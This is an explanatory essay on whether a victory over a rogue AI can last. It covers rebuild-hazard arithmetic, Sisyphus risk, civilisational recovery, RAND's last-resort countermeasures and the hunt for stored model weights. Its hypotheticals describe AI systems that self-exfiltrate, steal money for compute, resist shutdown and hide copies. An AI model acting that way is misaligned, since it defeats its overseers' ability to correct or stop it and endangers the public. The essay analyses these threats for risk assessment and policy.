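# After a dangerous AI is defeated: whether the victory can last, and why AI might be rebuilt

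## What it would mean to defeat a dangerous AI for good

Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI is about how people might keep or lose control of a very capable system. A smaller body of work covers what happens afterwards. Suppose people lose control of an AI system and then defeat it by switching it off, destroying the machines it runs on, or outlawing the technology. Their victory may end the danger, or it may only delay it until somebody builds another such system. The difference affects how much people should be willing to sacrifice to win, and what they should do next.

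Suppose a company trains an AI system to manage computer networks. The system starts copying itself to machines outside the company, steals money to rent more of them, and blocks every attempt to switch it off. Governments cut the power to the data centres where it runs, then destroy the buildings and everything in them. The attacks stop, and nothing comparable happens for ten years. Then a different company in another country, using new chips and published methods, trains a system of about the same ability, and it also gets out of control. The governments fought the first system competently, but stopping it left in place most of what it takes to make such systems.

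The core of an AI system is a model, which the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. During training, a very long list of numbers, the *weights*, is adjusted repeatedly until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Engineers measure the total arithmetic used to make a model, its *training compute*, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, so a group that has the weights is in a much stronger position than a group that has to start from nothing.

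*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a law article on the duty of states to regulate AI, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose manufacture requires sophisticated knowledge and leaves traces that outsiders can monitor. It says that "AI is code" and that computing power is all anyone needs to run it. That is true of a finished model, but building a new one also requires training compute, data and people with the right skills, a difference the article passes over rather quickly. Any hope of a lasting victory depends largely on how hard those are to get back.

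*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. The Singapore glossary defines *control* as watching a system after someone has built it and stepping in when it misbehaves. Druzin and colleagues sort AI systems into four cases by whether they are aligned and whether people can control them. The worst case is a misaligned system that nobody can control. From here on, *rogue AI* means an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. It need not have taken charge of anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

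Here, *suppression* means any attempt to end the danger by shutting AI down, destroying its hardware or forbidding its development. The most extreme case is a *destructive reset*, a loss of technology so large that nobody can build or run advanced AI any longer. Successful suppression solves a control problem but does nothing for alignment. If the next system's developers know no more about alignment than the first system's did, they can expect the same trouble.

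### Four outcomes after an apparent victory

Druzin and colleagues give several reasons why an attempt to shut down a dangerous AI might fail. The system might resist, spread copies across the internet so that no central switch exists, become so embedded in power grids and banking that shutting it down would wreck them, or hide until it was too late to act. They grant that people might still succeed, but add that success would not guarantee keeping the system shut away for good. They do not explain how the danger would return. It could return in three ways, and there is a fourth case in which it does not return.

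1. **A surviving copy recovers.** One instance kept running somewhere, unnoticed, and rebuilds its position from there.
2. **Someone restores the same system from storage.** No copy is running, but the weights sit on a backup drive or a thief's disk, and a person loads them onto suitable hardware out of curiosity, for profit or to win a war.
3. **Someone builds a different successor.** Every copy of the old weights is gone. People train a new AI of comparable or greater ability, perhaps with no connection to the first. This is what happens in the made-up case.
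4. **Nothing dangerous returns.** Either nobody builds advanced AI again, or people do build it and keep it under control.

These differences affect which countermeasures work. Recovery and restoration both depend on the old weights, so finding and erasing every copy prevents both, but it leaves the third outcome, training a new system, as likely as before. Wrecking the world's advanced chips hinders all three for as long as the shortage lasts. A ban can discourage people from restoring an old system or training a new one, but it can't stop a copy that is already running by itself. People can therefore truthfully say "we destroyed it" when they have done nothing to block the most likely way for a dangerous AI to return.

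The old AI brings itself back only in the first outcome. In the next two, people build a dangerous AI again, usually for reasons that seem good to them at the time. Much of the problem is therefore political and economic, so history offers some useful evidence even though nobody has yet fought a war against an AI.

The fourth outcome would include both a world that gave up advanced AI forever and one that returned to it forty years later with reliable alignment methods. Lasting safety from rogue AI is different from a lasting absence of AI, and a plan for one may be a poor plan for the other.

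### Durable victory

A *durable victory* is suppression of a dangerous AI that leaves a low chance of ever facing an uncontrolled successor. This standard is demanding because it has no time limit.

The *rebuild hazard* is the chance, in a given year, that somebody builds a dangerous successor if nobody has done so yet. If it is h₁ in the first year after the victory, h₂ in the second, and so on, the chance of getting through n years without a dangerous successor is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). If the hazard stays at 1%, the world has about a 90% chance of getting through the first ten years, which would feel like success. But it has only about a 37% chance of getting through a century, and about a one in 23,000 chance of getting through a thousand years. Victory can't be durable under any constant hazard above zero, however small, because a dangerous successor becomes nearly certain over enough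 time.

Suppose instead that the hazard starts at the same 1% and halves every ten years. Then the chance that a dangerous successor ever appears is only about 14%. So the hazard has to fall fast enough that the yearly chances add up to little. These percentages are illustrations. Nobody has measured a rebuild hazard for AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could in advance.

Defeating a dangerous AI could delay a successor for years or for generations, or it could end the danger permanently. If the delay lasts only years, the engineers who built the first system are still working or recently retired, their papers are still online, and voters remember why they supported the ban. After generations, all those people are dead. Rebuilding then depends on records and skills that were passed on, and keeping the ban depends on descendants caring about a danger they never saw. The danger ends permanently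 when the risk of a dangerous successor falls to almost nothing, because people cannot build one, do not want to, or know how to build a safe one.

People living ten years after the victory could not easily tell whether it would last, because the quiet decade in the made-up case would look the same to them as the first decade of a permanent peace.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that people might destroy their machines and have to worry about them again is more than 150 years old. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines were a kind of mechanical life that kept evolving and might one day supplant humanity. He developed this idea in three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The people of Erewhon had advanced machinery until a scholar convinced them that it would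 eventually rule them. They haggled over a cutoff, then destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years and banned new ones. But they kept the broken machines in a museum, along with a copy of the scholar's book, which the narrator finds and translates.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt against thinking machines. The victors outlawed any machine that imitates a human mind and trained people to do the work of computers. The ban holds for a very long time, though not completely. In the later novels, engineers from the planet Ix sell devices that come close to breaking it, including a machine that steers starships, a job that had been the monopoly of a guild of human navigators.

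The *Terminator* films show two ways the danger can return after a victory. In the second film (1991), the heroes destroy the research that would have led to Skynet, a military AI that starts a nuclear war. In the third (2003), Skynet is built anyway, a few years late. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) discards the third film's storyline. In this version the heroes did prevent Skynet, but decades later another AI called Legion, built for cyberwarfare, causes much the same disaster. This is a pure example of the third outcome, because preventing one system did not stop people from building another.

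The idea comes from fiction, but fiction is not evidence for it. A sixth *Terminator* film needed an enemy, and Herbert would have had little use for a ban that nobody tested. The stories are useful for laying out possibilities, but not for judging how likely any of them is.

The first serious treatment of the problem for a real technology concerned nuclear weapons. Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that humanity would have to live "for the rest of time" with the knowledge of how to destroy itself, even if it dismantled the warheads and filled in the silos. He concluded that disarmament was half the job, and that nations also needed a peaceful way to make the decisions they had until then made by war. Without that, he wrote, every clash between nations would tempt them to take up the weapons again.

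Critics complained that the book gave no road map, and Schell wrote *The Abolition* (1984) to answer them, as the historian Martin Sherwin explained in an interview with the Library of America. *The Abolition* proposed that nuclear powers dismantle their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. A country that cheated would gain little, since its rivals would rearm too. The plan therefore depends on the same indelible knowledge that looks like the flaw in any disarmament plan.

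It is debatable how indelible that knowledge is. In a 2010 paper cited by Foreign Policy In Focus, Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute accepted that nobody could erase the basic knowledge but pointed out that there are many levels of it. Some experts told him that a workforce with no experience of building or testing the existing American warheads might barely be able to reproduce them. The ability to build a compact missile warhead may fade even if the ability to build a crude bomb does not.

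### What a delay is worth

Schell's argument gives a reason to want a delay even if nothing better is available. Roy McFarlane (1984), reviewing *The Abolition* for a Canadian peace paper, traced this reason to Schell's earlier book. With missiles on alert, humanity is moments from annihilation. Taking the warheads off the missiles extends that to the time needed to put them back, and taking the warheads apart extends it to months or years. Nobody has forgotten how to build the weapons, but a false alarm or a leader's lapse in judgment can no longer end the world. McFarlane liked this idea but disliked how Schell went on to use the same interval to reassure governments that they could always rearm.

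The two uses do conflict. John Clarke, a reader who defended the book in a letter to The New York Review of Books in October 1984, estimated that rearming would take about a month. Lord Zuckerman, who had given the book a hostile review there, replied that no country could rearm that fast from nothing, and that the nuclear powers would not give up their weapons anyway. If Zuckerman was right that rearming would take longer, Schell's deterrent was weaker than he hoped, but his safety margin was wider.

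In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) thought that a short delay before countries could rebuild their weapons could be worse than no delay. He suggested that having the bomb means being able to produce a certain number of weapons by a certain date. The United States needed about five years to produce its first two, while India, having built them before, might need a few weeks. In a disarmed world, he argued, a dozen or so countries would keep plans to rebuild at a moment's notice and to strike each other's facilities, and in a crisis the advantage would go to whoever finished first. He also doubted that inspectors could find every hidden stock, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. Inspectors would have similar difficulty finding stored AI model weights.

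Schelling was writing about bombs, and the parallel with AI has limits, because a state can deter a rival with a rebuilt arsenal but not usefully with a rebuilt AI it cannot control. His warning about timing still seems to apply. If several states could each retrain a dangerous system within months, and each suspected the others of starting, they would have strong reasons to hurry at the expense of care. This danger is smaller if rebuilding would take a decade or more, because a head start of a few weeks would matter less.

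The main potential benefit of a longer delay is learning how to build the next system safely. Druzin and colleagues discuss a possible fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within months or even minutes. People would then have very little time to solve the control problem if they had not already solved it. Suppression gives them more time to work on it before a takeoff. It is uncertain whether they would use that time well, and the lull might leave researchers with no advanced systems to study. Everyone alive during the delay would also get to live through it.

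However, wrecking much of the world's technology to gain a delay does great harm in itself. It also makes civilisation go through the dangerous stage of AI development again, which adds what the philosopher William MacAskill calls Sisyphus risk. A delay of twenty years that does little damage may well be better than a ruinous one of fifty.

In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, Schell wrote that the latent ability to build nuclear weapons "can never be entirely erased." He therefore wanted the work to continue after the last warhead was gone, with further steps "below zero" that would make rearming harder and end in a law that treated mere possession as a crime against humanity. In terms of the arithmetic above, he wanted each safe year to lower the hazard of the next. A delay could then become a durable victory, but only if people keep working against a danger they seem to have already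 beaten.

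## How repeated rebuilding adds to the total risk

Schell hoped that each safe year would make the next one safer, but the victory can last indefinitely only if the risk falls fast enough. If the chance of a dangerous AI being rebuilt stays at 1% a year, the world is almost certain to face one eventually. Suppose instead that the annual chance starts five times higher, at 5%, but falls by a tenth each year, to 4.5%, then 4.05%, and so on. The chance of never seeing a dangerous successor is then about 60%.

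A yearly hazard that starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year leaves a better chance of lasting safety than a constant one, because its sum is finite: 5% plus 4.5% plus 4.05% and so on comes to 50%. When the separate hazards are small, the chance of escaping all of them is roughly e^(−S), where S is their sum. Here that gives about 61%, close to the exact figure of about 60%. Under a constant hazard, S grows without limit. A victory can be durable only if S is finite, but S must also be small, since few people would call a 40% chance of failure low. Keeping the chance of ever facing a dangerous successor to 5% requires the hazards of all future years to add up to about 5%.

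In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) analysed the same problem for a different danger. They gave war a starting annual probability and reduced it by some proportion each year. If that proportion stays the same, the probability that war ever happens is below 1, whatever the starting point. If the annual probability never falls, war is certain eventually. They also considered a case that is arguably closer to how governments behave, in which the proportion itself shrinks at a constant rate. War is eventually certain in that case too, because the annual probability levels off above zero. For instance, if a 5% annual probability falls by a tenth after the first year, a twentieth after the second, a fortieth after the third and so on, it never gets below 4%.

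The illustrative figures below apply this arithmetic to the rebuild hazard.

| Yearly rebuild hazard | Chance of no dangerous successor in 100 years | Chance of none ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0% |
| 5%, falling by a tenth each year | 60% | 60% |
| 5%, falling by a hundredth each year | 4% | 0.6% |
| 5%, with a cut that starts at a tenth and halves each year | 1.5% | 0% |
| 5% divided by the number of the year | 77% | 0% |

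The last row shows that a dangerous successor can be certain to arrive eventually but still take a very long time. The hazard is 5% in the first year, 2.5% in the second and 1.67% in the third. If it continues in this pattern, its sum is infinite, so a dangerous successor does eventually arrive. But the chance of having avoided one is still about 49% after a million years. For more than 13,000 years, that chance is higher than in the world where the hazard falls by a tenth each year. For anyone who cares mostly about the next few thousand years, the early hazards matter as well as the sum.

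A ban on all technological development would be a poor way to make the hazard fall. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that once any risky technology exists, further development can lower risk in two ways. It brings protective technologies sooner, and it makes societies richer, so that they are willing to spend more on safety. The growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero in their analysis, and may be high. After a victory over a rogue AI, growth could also add to the risk, because general progress in chips and software makes a successor cheaper to build. Still, their argument is a reason not to assume that stopping all development is the cautious choice.

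### When a setback sends civilisation round again

The rebuild hazard covers the wait for the first dangerous successor. If people defeat that one too, with heavy losses, the wait may start again. MacAskill's model of Sisyphus risk adds up the danger over all the rounds. He posted it as a working draft in December 2025, and says he used AI wherever he could and went from the basic idea to the draft in about a day's work. His inputs are guesses, but anyone can check the algebra.

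A run here means one passage through the dangerous stage of AI development. It has probability p of ending in an existential catastrophe, which kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. If it doesn't, it has probability q of ending in a catastrophic setback, which MacAskill defines as a catastrophe that returns civilisation to the technology it had at least a hundred years before. Otherwise civilisation gets out safely. The chance of a setback is therefore (1 − p)q, and the chance of a safe exit is (1 − p)(1 − q).

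Let E be the chance that existential catastrophe comes eventually, in this run or a later one. If a setback puts civilisation back where it started, the eventual chance of catastrophe from that point is E again. So

E = p + (1 − p)qE,

and moving the terms with E to one side gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

With p and q both at 10%, E is 0.1/0.91, or 11.0%, so possible reruns add one percentage point. If q is 50% instead, E is 0.1/0.55, or 18.2%, nearly double the risk of a single run. The average number of runs is 1 divided by the same denominator, or about 1.1 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

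If the chance of a setback is modest, so is the extra risk, as MacAskill acknowledges. When p and q are both 10%, cutting p by one percentage point does ten times as much good as cutting q by one point, because p applies to every run, whereas q adds risk only by causing extra runs. The model makes a bigger difference to the estimated risk from disasters that rarely kill everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over a century at about 0.1%. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that nuclear war causes a setback after advanced AI has arrived, followed by a rerun with a 10% risk. That adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, five times Ord's figure.

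The formula assumes that every run is equally risky. MacAskill expects a rerun to go worse, because he thinks society today is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar. In his example, the first run carries a 5% risk, the rerun carries a 20% risk, and the chance of a setback is 10%. The extra risk is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.9%. He rounds this to 2%, which is 40% of the first run's risk.

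These totals give the risk as seen before the first run. For people who have just beaten a rogue AI by wrecking the world's technology, the setback has already happened, so the factor (1 − p)q drops out and they or their descendants face the full risk of the next run. In MacAskill's example, that risk is 20% rather than 1.9%.

Two of his routes to a setback involve AI directly. In one, a coalition of powerful AIs tries to seize control and fails, but the fight leads to nuclear exchanges, cyberattacks on vital infrastructure or the near-total destruction of the power grid. The other route is slower, and he calls it more speculative. Humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI with some bad scares, and a mass movement wins a complete ban on it. Birth rates keep falling steeply, and over the centuries key industries shut down and institutions of learning decline. By 2400 perhaps a few hundred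 million people are left, in societies that can no longer sustain advanced chipmaking. Eventually the population grows back and has to go through the development of advanced AI again.

Some readers of the draft thought q was too high, and others thought it was too low. One doubted the story about birth rates, because groups that have many children tend to replace groups that stop having them. Another thought 10% was too high because AI systems and robots don't catch diseases or depend on farming, and a small number of them could preserve nearly every human skill. That is a fair point about pandemics, but it offers little reassurance after a war against AI, in which people would probably have destroyed those machines. Others thought the hundred-year threshold was too strict, since losing even ten years could mean repeating much of the dangerous period. One of them suggested defining the setback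 as the loss of every aligned AI, however few years are lost, which a fairly small war could cause.

### Whether the runs are independent

The most serious objection to the model is that it assumes the runs are independent. Multiplying their risks treats them like tosses of a fair coin, where you learn nothing about the second toss from the first. But suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. Before the first toss you would give heads a 50% chance, just as with the fair coin. After seeing one head, you know that every later toss will be a head.

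Alignment may be like the second coin. Perhaps the methods that developers would naturally try either work on very capable systems or don't, and nobody knows which. A civilisation that has aligned such a system once would then know that they work. If it later loses everything in a pandemic, including its records, its descendants may have to rediscover the methods, but the methods will still work. On this view, a 10% risk in the first run stays a 10% risk in total however many setbacks follow, rather than rising to 11.0% or 18.2%.

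Commenters on the draft readily agreed with the objection, with some qualifications. Few people are uncertain in only one way. Someone might give some weight to worlds where alignment always works, some to worlds where it never does, and the rest to worlds where it fails 20% or 60% of the time. A success then shifts weight towards the easier worlds without removing the risk. Another commenter argued that the discount applies equally to alignment work today. In a world where the outcome is fixed, that work doesn't help in the first run either, so anyone deciding what to do should mostly consider the worlds where it isn't fixed. This is a reasonable point about priorities, but it doesn't restore the original estimate of the risk.

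After a victory by destruction, the same reasoning counts against the survivors. They never aligned the AI they beat, and they watched it turn hostile. If separate attempts to build AI have something in common, that failure is evidence that the next AI could turn hostile too.

A made-up example shows how much one system's behavior can change the forecast for the next. Suppose very capable AI systems turn hostile 10% of the time in a good world and 90% of the time in a bad one. People think the two worlds are equally likely, so they give the first system a 50% chance of turning hostile. If it does turn hostile, which is nine times as likely in the bad world, the odds that they are in the bad world rise from even to nine to one, or 90%. The chance that the next system turns hostile is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. If the first system had behaved well instead, that chance would be 18%.

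The size of the increase depends on how far apart the rates in the two worlds are. If the rates were 40% and 60%, one hostile system would raise the forecast only from 50% to 52%, and if everybody knew the rate was exactly 50%, the forecast wouldn't change. The example also assumes that the next developers build a similar system in a similar way, though they might have learned from the first disaster.

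The survivors' victory is also some evidence that people can beat systems of this kind, and a hostile AI that loses is not an existential catastrophe. It is hard to know how much weight to give this evidence, because only survivors keep records, so every recorded war of this kind will be one that people won. A single narrow win, in a war that left the world without most of its technology, also isn't strong grounds for expecting a second.

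### Recurrent collapse

People could fight a rogue AI, lose their technology, rebuild it and fight another, perhaps indefinitely. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls endless cycles of this sort "recurrent collapse". He treats them as one of four broad families of futures, alongside extinction, a permanent plateau and a "posthuman" condition radically unlike ours, but he thinks such a cycle is unlikely to last.

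Bostrom doubts that a cycle of collapse and rebuilding could continue forever, because its cause would have to be very finely balanced. It would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those with better institutions or better luck, since otherwise one of them would eventually break the pattern. It would also have to be too weak ever to finish off the species. Bostrom compares this to a homeostatic mechanism, like a thermostat, that keeps civilisation within a narrow band. Even if the cycle lasted many thousands of years, he expects that humanity would eventually die out, become stable or change into something else.

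Rogue AI seems a poor fit for the thermostat pattern. For the cycle to continue, each new system would have to be powerful enough to force people into ruinous measures but still lose, and nobody could ever find a reliable alignment method or maintain a ban. MacAskill's model supports this. With p at 10% and q at 50%, the chance that a given run leads to another is 45%. The chance of five setbacks in a row is 1.8%, and of ten in a row about one in 2,900. Unless the chance of another run is 100%, the cycle eventually ends, though it could end in either safety or catastrophe.

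Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture also bears on the rebuild hazard. He conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Neglecting one line of research would only delay it, because general progress in instruments and understanding would eventually make the neglected work very easy. Bostrom lists ways the conjecture could be false. If it is roughly right, a world that gives up AI but continues with science can't count on staying unable to build it. He also notes that having a capability does not mean using it, so a society might be able to build dangerous AI and still choose not to.

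### Would civilisation recover at all?

Only a civilisation with advanced technology could rebuild AI. If the survivors of a destructive reset never regained that technology, they would be safe from rogue AI, though their situation would be bleak. High estimates of the chance of recovery are therefore good news for humanity, but they also make it less plausible that such a reset could end the threat permanently.

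The researcher Luisa Rodriguez thinks a collapse is exceedingly unlikely to lead directly to extinction if half of the population dies and the infrastructure survives. She thinks extinction is very unlikely if 90% die amid heavy damage and a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 people. Her best guess is that it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Stored food and goods would keep people alive while they learned to farm and fish, and scattered groups would be unlikely to all fail at once. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is about one in 3,000. That chance would be much higher if a single cause threatened all the groups, as an AI still hunting people would, so the estimate fits the case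 where people really have beaten the AI.

In a separate draft, written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez asked whether the survivors' descendants would regain modern technology even if they had to start from hunting and gathering. Farming looks easy to repeat, because people invented it independently in several regions once the climate settled after the last glacial period. Industry is harder to judge, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song China came close to one, while others think eighteenth-century Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Her best guess was that the right conditions take 10,000 years to arise, and she assumed that salvaged goods, books and remembered skills would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than the first time. She therefore estimated that recovery would take 100 to 3,700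 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions.

From these times she estimated the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%, using the same arithmetic as for a constant rebuild hazard. She assumed that natural threats have a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. At that rate, the chance of extinction is about one in 10,000 over 100 years and a few per cent over 33,000 years. The range is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers natural extinction during the wait but assumes that industry would return if people survived long enough.

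Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong. She later became somewhat more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme climate change could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. MacAskill is more confident of recovery, and puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95% even after a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people. Bostrom is also more confident, and finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that leaves humans alive but permanently unable to rebuild.

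A civilisation that regains its technology isn't necessarily safe, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe from a permanent endpoint such as extinction, and uses Q for the chance of avoiding every such endpoint after the catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to a permanent endpoint is then the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by (1 − Q). Estimates like Rodriguez's can't simply be used for Q, because people could rebuild and then lose permanently to the next AI. The paper has a second term for permanent losses that need no catastrophe, such as people gradually losing power to AI systems, and a rebuilt civilisation would face that risk too.

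*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a set of models posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that the analysis shouldn't stop at recovery. Its simplest model, like MacAskill's, uses the same odds in every round. In a second model, the odds worsen each time because each civilisation uses up the most accessible resources. The first rebuilders might still have coal, but their successors probably wouldn't have enough to be useful. Usable phosphorus, an essential ingredient of fertiliser, might run out around the second or third rebuilding. Rodriguez says that phosphorus won't limit farming for the next several centuries, but even if that's true, it may not help a civilisation three collapses from now.

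The total risk can rise considerably if the odds worsen with each run. In MacAskill's case, with p at 10% and q at 50%, the eventual risk was 18.2%. If p instead doubles with each run, to 20%, 40%, 80% and then certainty, the total rises to about 31%. Civilisation then has a limited number of attempts, however much time it has, and a war that uses up scarce materials is worse than one that leaves them in the ground. The forum post acknowledges that its models treat AI crudely and ignore how long each gap lasts. The length matters because forests would have regrown and the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air after 10,000 years, but much of the damage might remain after 500.

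For rogue AI in particular, energy scarcity would raise the risk in some ways and lower it in others. A civilisation short of energy would find it harder to pay for safety research and stable institutions, but also harder to make advanced chips and power the data centres needed to train a dangerous successor.

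## Whether the defeated AI is really gone

The rebuild hazard covers only new systems. A remaining copy of the defeated AI could bring the danger back without anyone building a new one, so the survivors would first want to know whether they had eliminated every copy.

Whether a defeated AI is really gone depends on how far it had spread. People can shut down an AI confined to one building by cutting the power. But as Vox pointed out in January 2026, ordinary commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so cutting the power at one site would not stop them.

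### Last-resort weapons against a spreading AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, considered three extreme measures a government could take against an AI that had already spread around the world. They were an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and other AI programs sent to fight the rogue one. He chose them because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He assumed a threat so grave that enormous collateral damage might be acceptable.

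A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a very fast, intense pulse that creates high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so a piece of metal one centimetre long, acting as an antenna, would pick up about 500 volts. That could permanently damage the small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more, so devices attached to long cables are the most vulnerable.

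Buildings weaken the pulse before it reaches the electronics inside. In Vermeer's example, a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth, so the same centimetre of metal would pick up about 50 volts. Masonry and concrete block less of the pulse, but still a significant amount. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against the pulse too, though how much is hard to predict. Vermeer thinks the materials and design of large data centres, the most obvious targets, may shield them especially well.

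The pulse from one explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them, directly underneath, get more than three quarters of the peak strength. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. As an extreme example of a global attack, he supposes that a tenth of the world's land needs a strong pulse. That is about 15 million of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land, and would take about 150 detonations. Covering all of the land at the same rate would take about 1,500. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between detonations, but how long is unknown.

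Even if enough warheads were available, Vermeer sees no practical way to learn how much damage they would do to real equipment without setting one off. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. The attack could also wreck the power grid, which would hurt people as well as the AI. If the AI then recovered, perhaps from backups, people would have crippled the computers, communications and electricity they needed to fight it. He concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that where people can identify specific targets, a simpler measure such as cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better.

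The damage from the pulse depends partly on whether a device is switched on and what cables it is connected to. A backup drive in a cupboard is switched off and unplugged, so the pulse would probably do the least harm to the copies that matter most after the fighting ends.

An internet shutdown could stop an AI from spreading to new machines and make it harder for separate copies to coordinate. But each copy would stay on its machine after the connection was lost, as a document would. Vermeer therefore describes a shutdown as containment, and says that people would have to eradicate the AI by some other means and organise that work without the internet.

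Containment may not be possible. The internet has no central off switch, and Vermeer thinks it could not be completely physically disconnected quickly enough to help. Partial measures would mostly disrupt services designed for human convenience, which a capable AI might manage without. They would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services, so a government could not keep the measures in place for long. If copies of the AI remain when the connections are restored, the shutdown will have done little more than delay it.

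Using AI against AI is the only one of the three approaches aimed at removing the copies one by one. Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies and delete them. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but calls them highly speculative. Nobody has built one that could do this, and any such tool would have to beat an opponent that adapts.

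The hunter/killer also has to stay under human control, and that may conflict with winning. Strict limits might make it lose to a rogue AI that has none, but if it has enough independence to win, it might be hard to call off afterwards. Its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks this advantage might be large enough to make up for the limits. If it isn't, and the makers loosen their control, they could create a second dangerous AI before they had defeated the first.

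Vermeer's analysis, which he calls preliminary, gives good reasons to doubt that one country could quickly defeat an AI that has spread, but it does not show that such an AI is unbeatable. He left out missile strikes on power stations and computing facilities because he thought they would be hard to carry out worldwide, and he did not study what many countries could do together under a plan agreed in advance. He expects coordinated local, regional and national action to be more useful than any single global measure.

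Officials who have played through such a crisis were also pessimistic. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises that RAND ran over two months from the spring of 2025. Analysts and current and former American officials played the president's senior security advisers. They first responded to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, then learned one imaginary week later that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and had spread through computer systems worldwide. Many participants thought that an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. Because the scenario assumed that the AI had already spread very widely, their view is weak evidence about how likely people would be to lose, though it is better evidence of what officials think they lack.

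Participants wanted a way to identify compromised systems, track them and shut them down. They would also need a list of those systems after a victory, to know which machines to check for the AI. They wanted to restore vital services such as finance, food supply and health care from backups. This is sensible, but restoring a backup made after the AI got in could bring the AI back too.

### Copies in storage

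People can find a running AI by what it does and by the electricity and hardware it uses, but stored weights do nothing and need hardly any space. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Such a drive would be easier to hide than Schelling's plutonium and much easier to duplicate.

If the developer kept the weights private, it should know where it stored them, which computing firms it used and who had access. Investigators could search outwards from there, though they might miss a forgotten backup or a stolen copy. They would also need to find any copies made before the AI went rogue. Such a copy would have no record of the later fight, but if the tendency to escape human control came from training, the older copy would have it too.

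Even searchers who are very likely to find any given copy of the AI may not find them all. If there are 100 copies and searchers have a 99% chance of finding each one, they have a 37% chance of finding all of them. With 1,000 copies, they would need about a 99.995% chance of finding each one to have a 95% chance of finding them all. These figures assume that finding one copy doesn't change the chance of finding another. In practice, a single record might lead searchers to hundreds of copies that they would miss if the record were lost.

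If the defeated AI was an open-weight model, finding every copy is close to hopeless, because anyone may have downloaded it and nobody keeps a list. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) notes that after releasing such a model, the developer can never withdraw it, control who uses it or watch for misuse. People can remove the model's safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private machines. AISI therefore describes the release of a dangerous open-weight model as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

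The leading closed models have so far been more capable than the leading open ones, so the first AI to force a worldwide response may well be closed. Even if people tracked down every copy of it, many slightly weaker models might remain. How safe people would be then depends partly on how much weaker those models are.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind. Its researchers combined many tests of ability into one score. They measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. This was similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5,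 which OpenAI released about eight months apart. Epoch's previous estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

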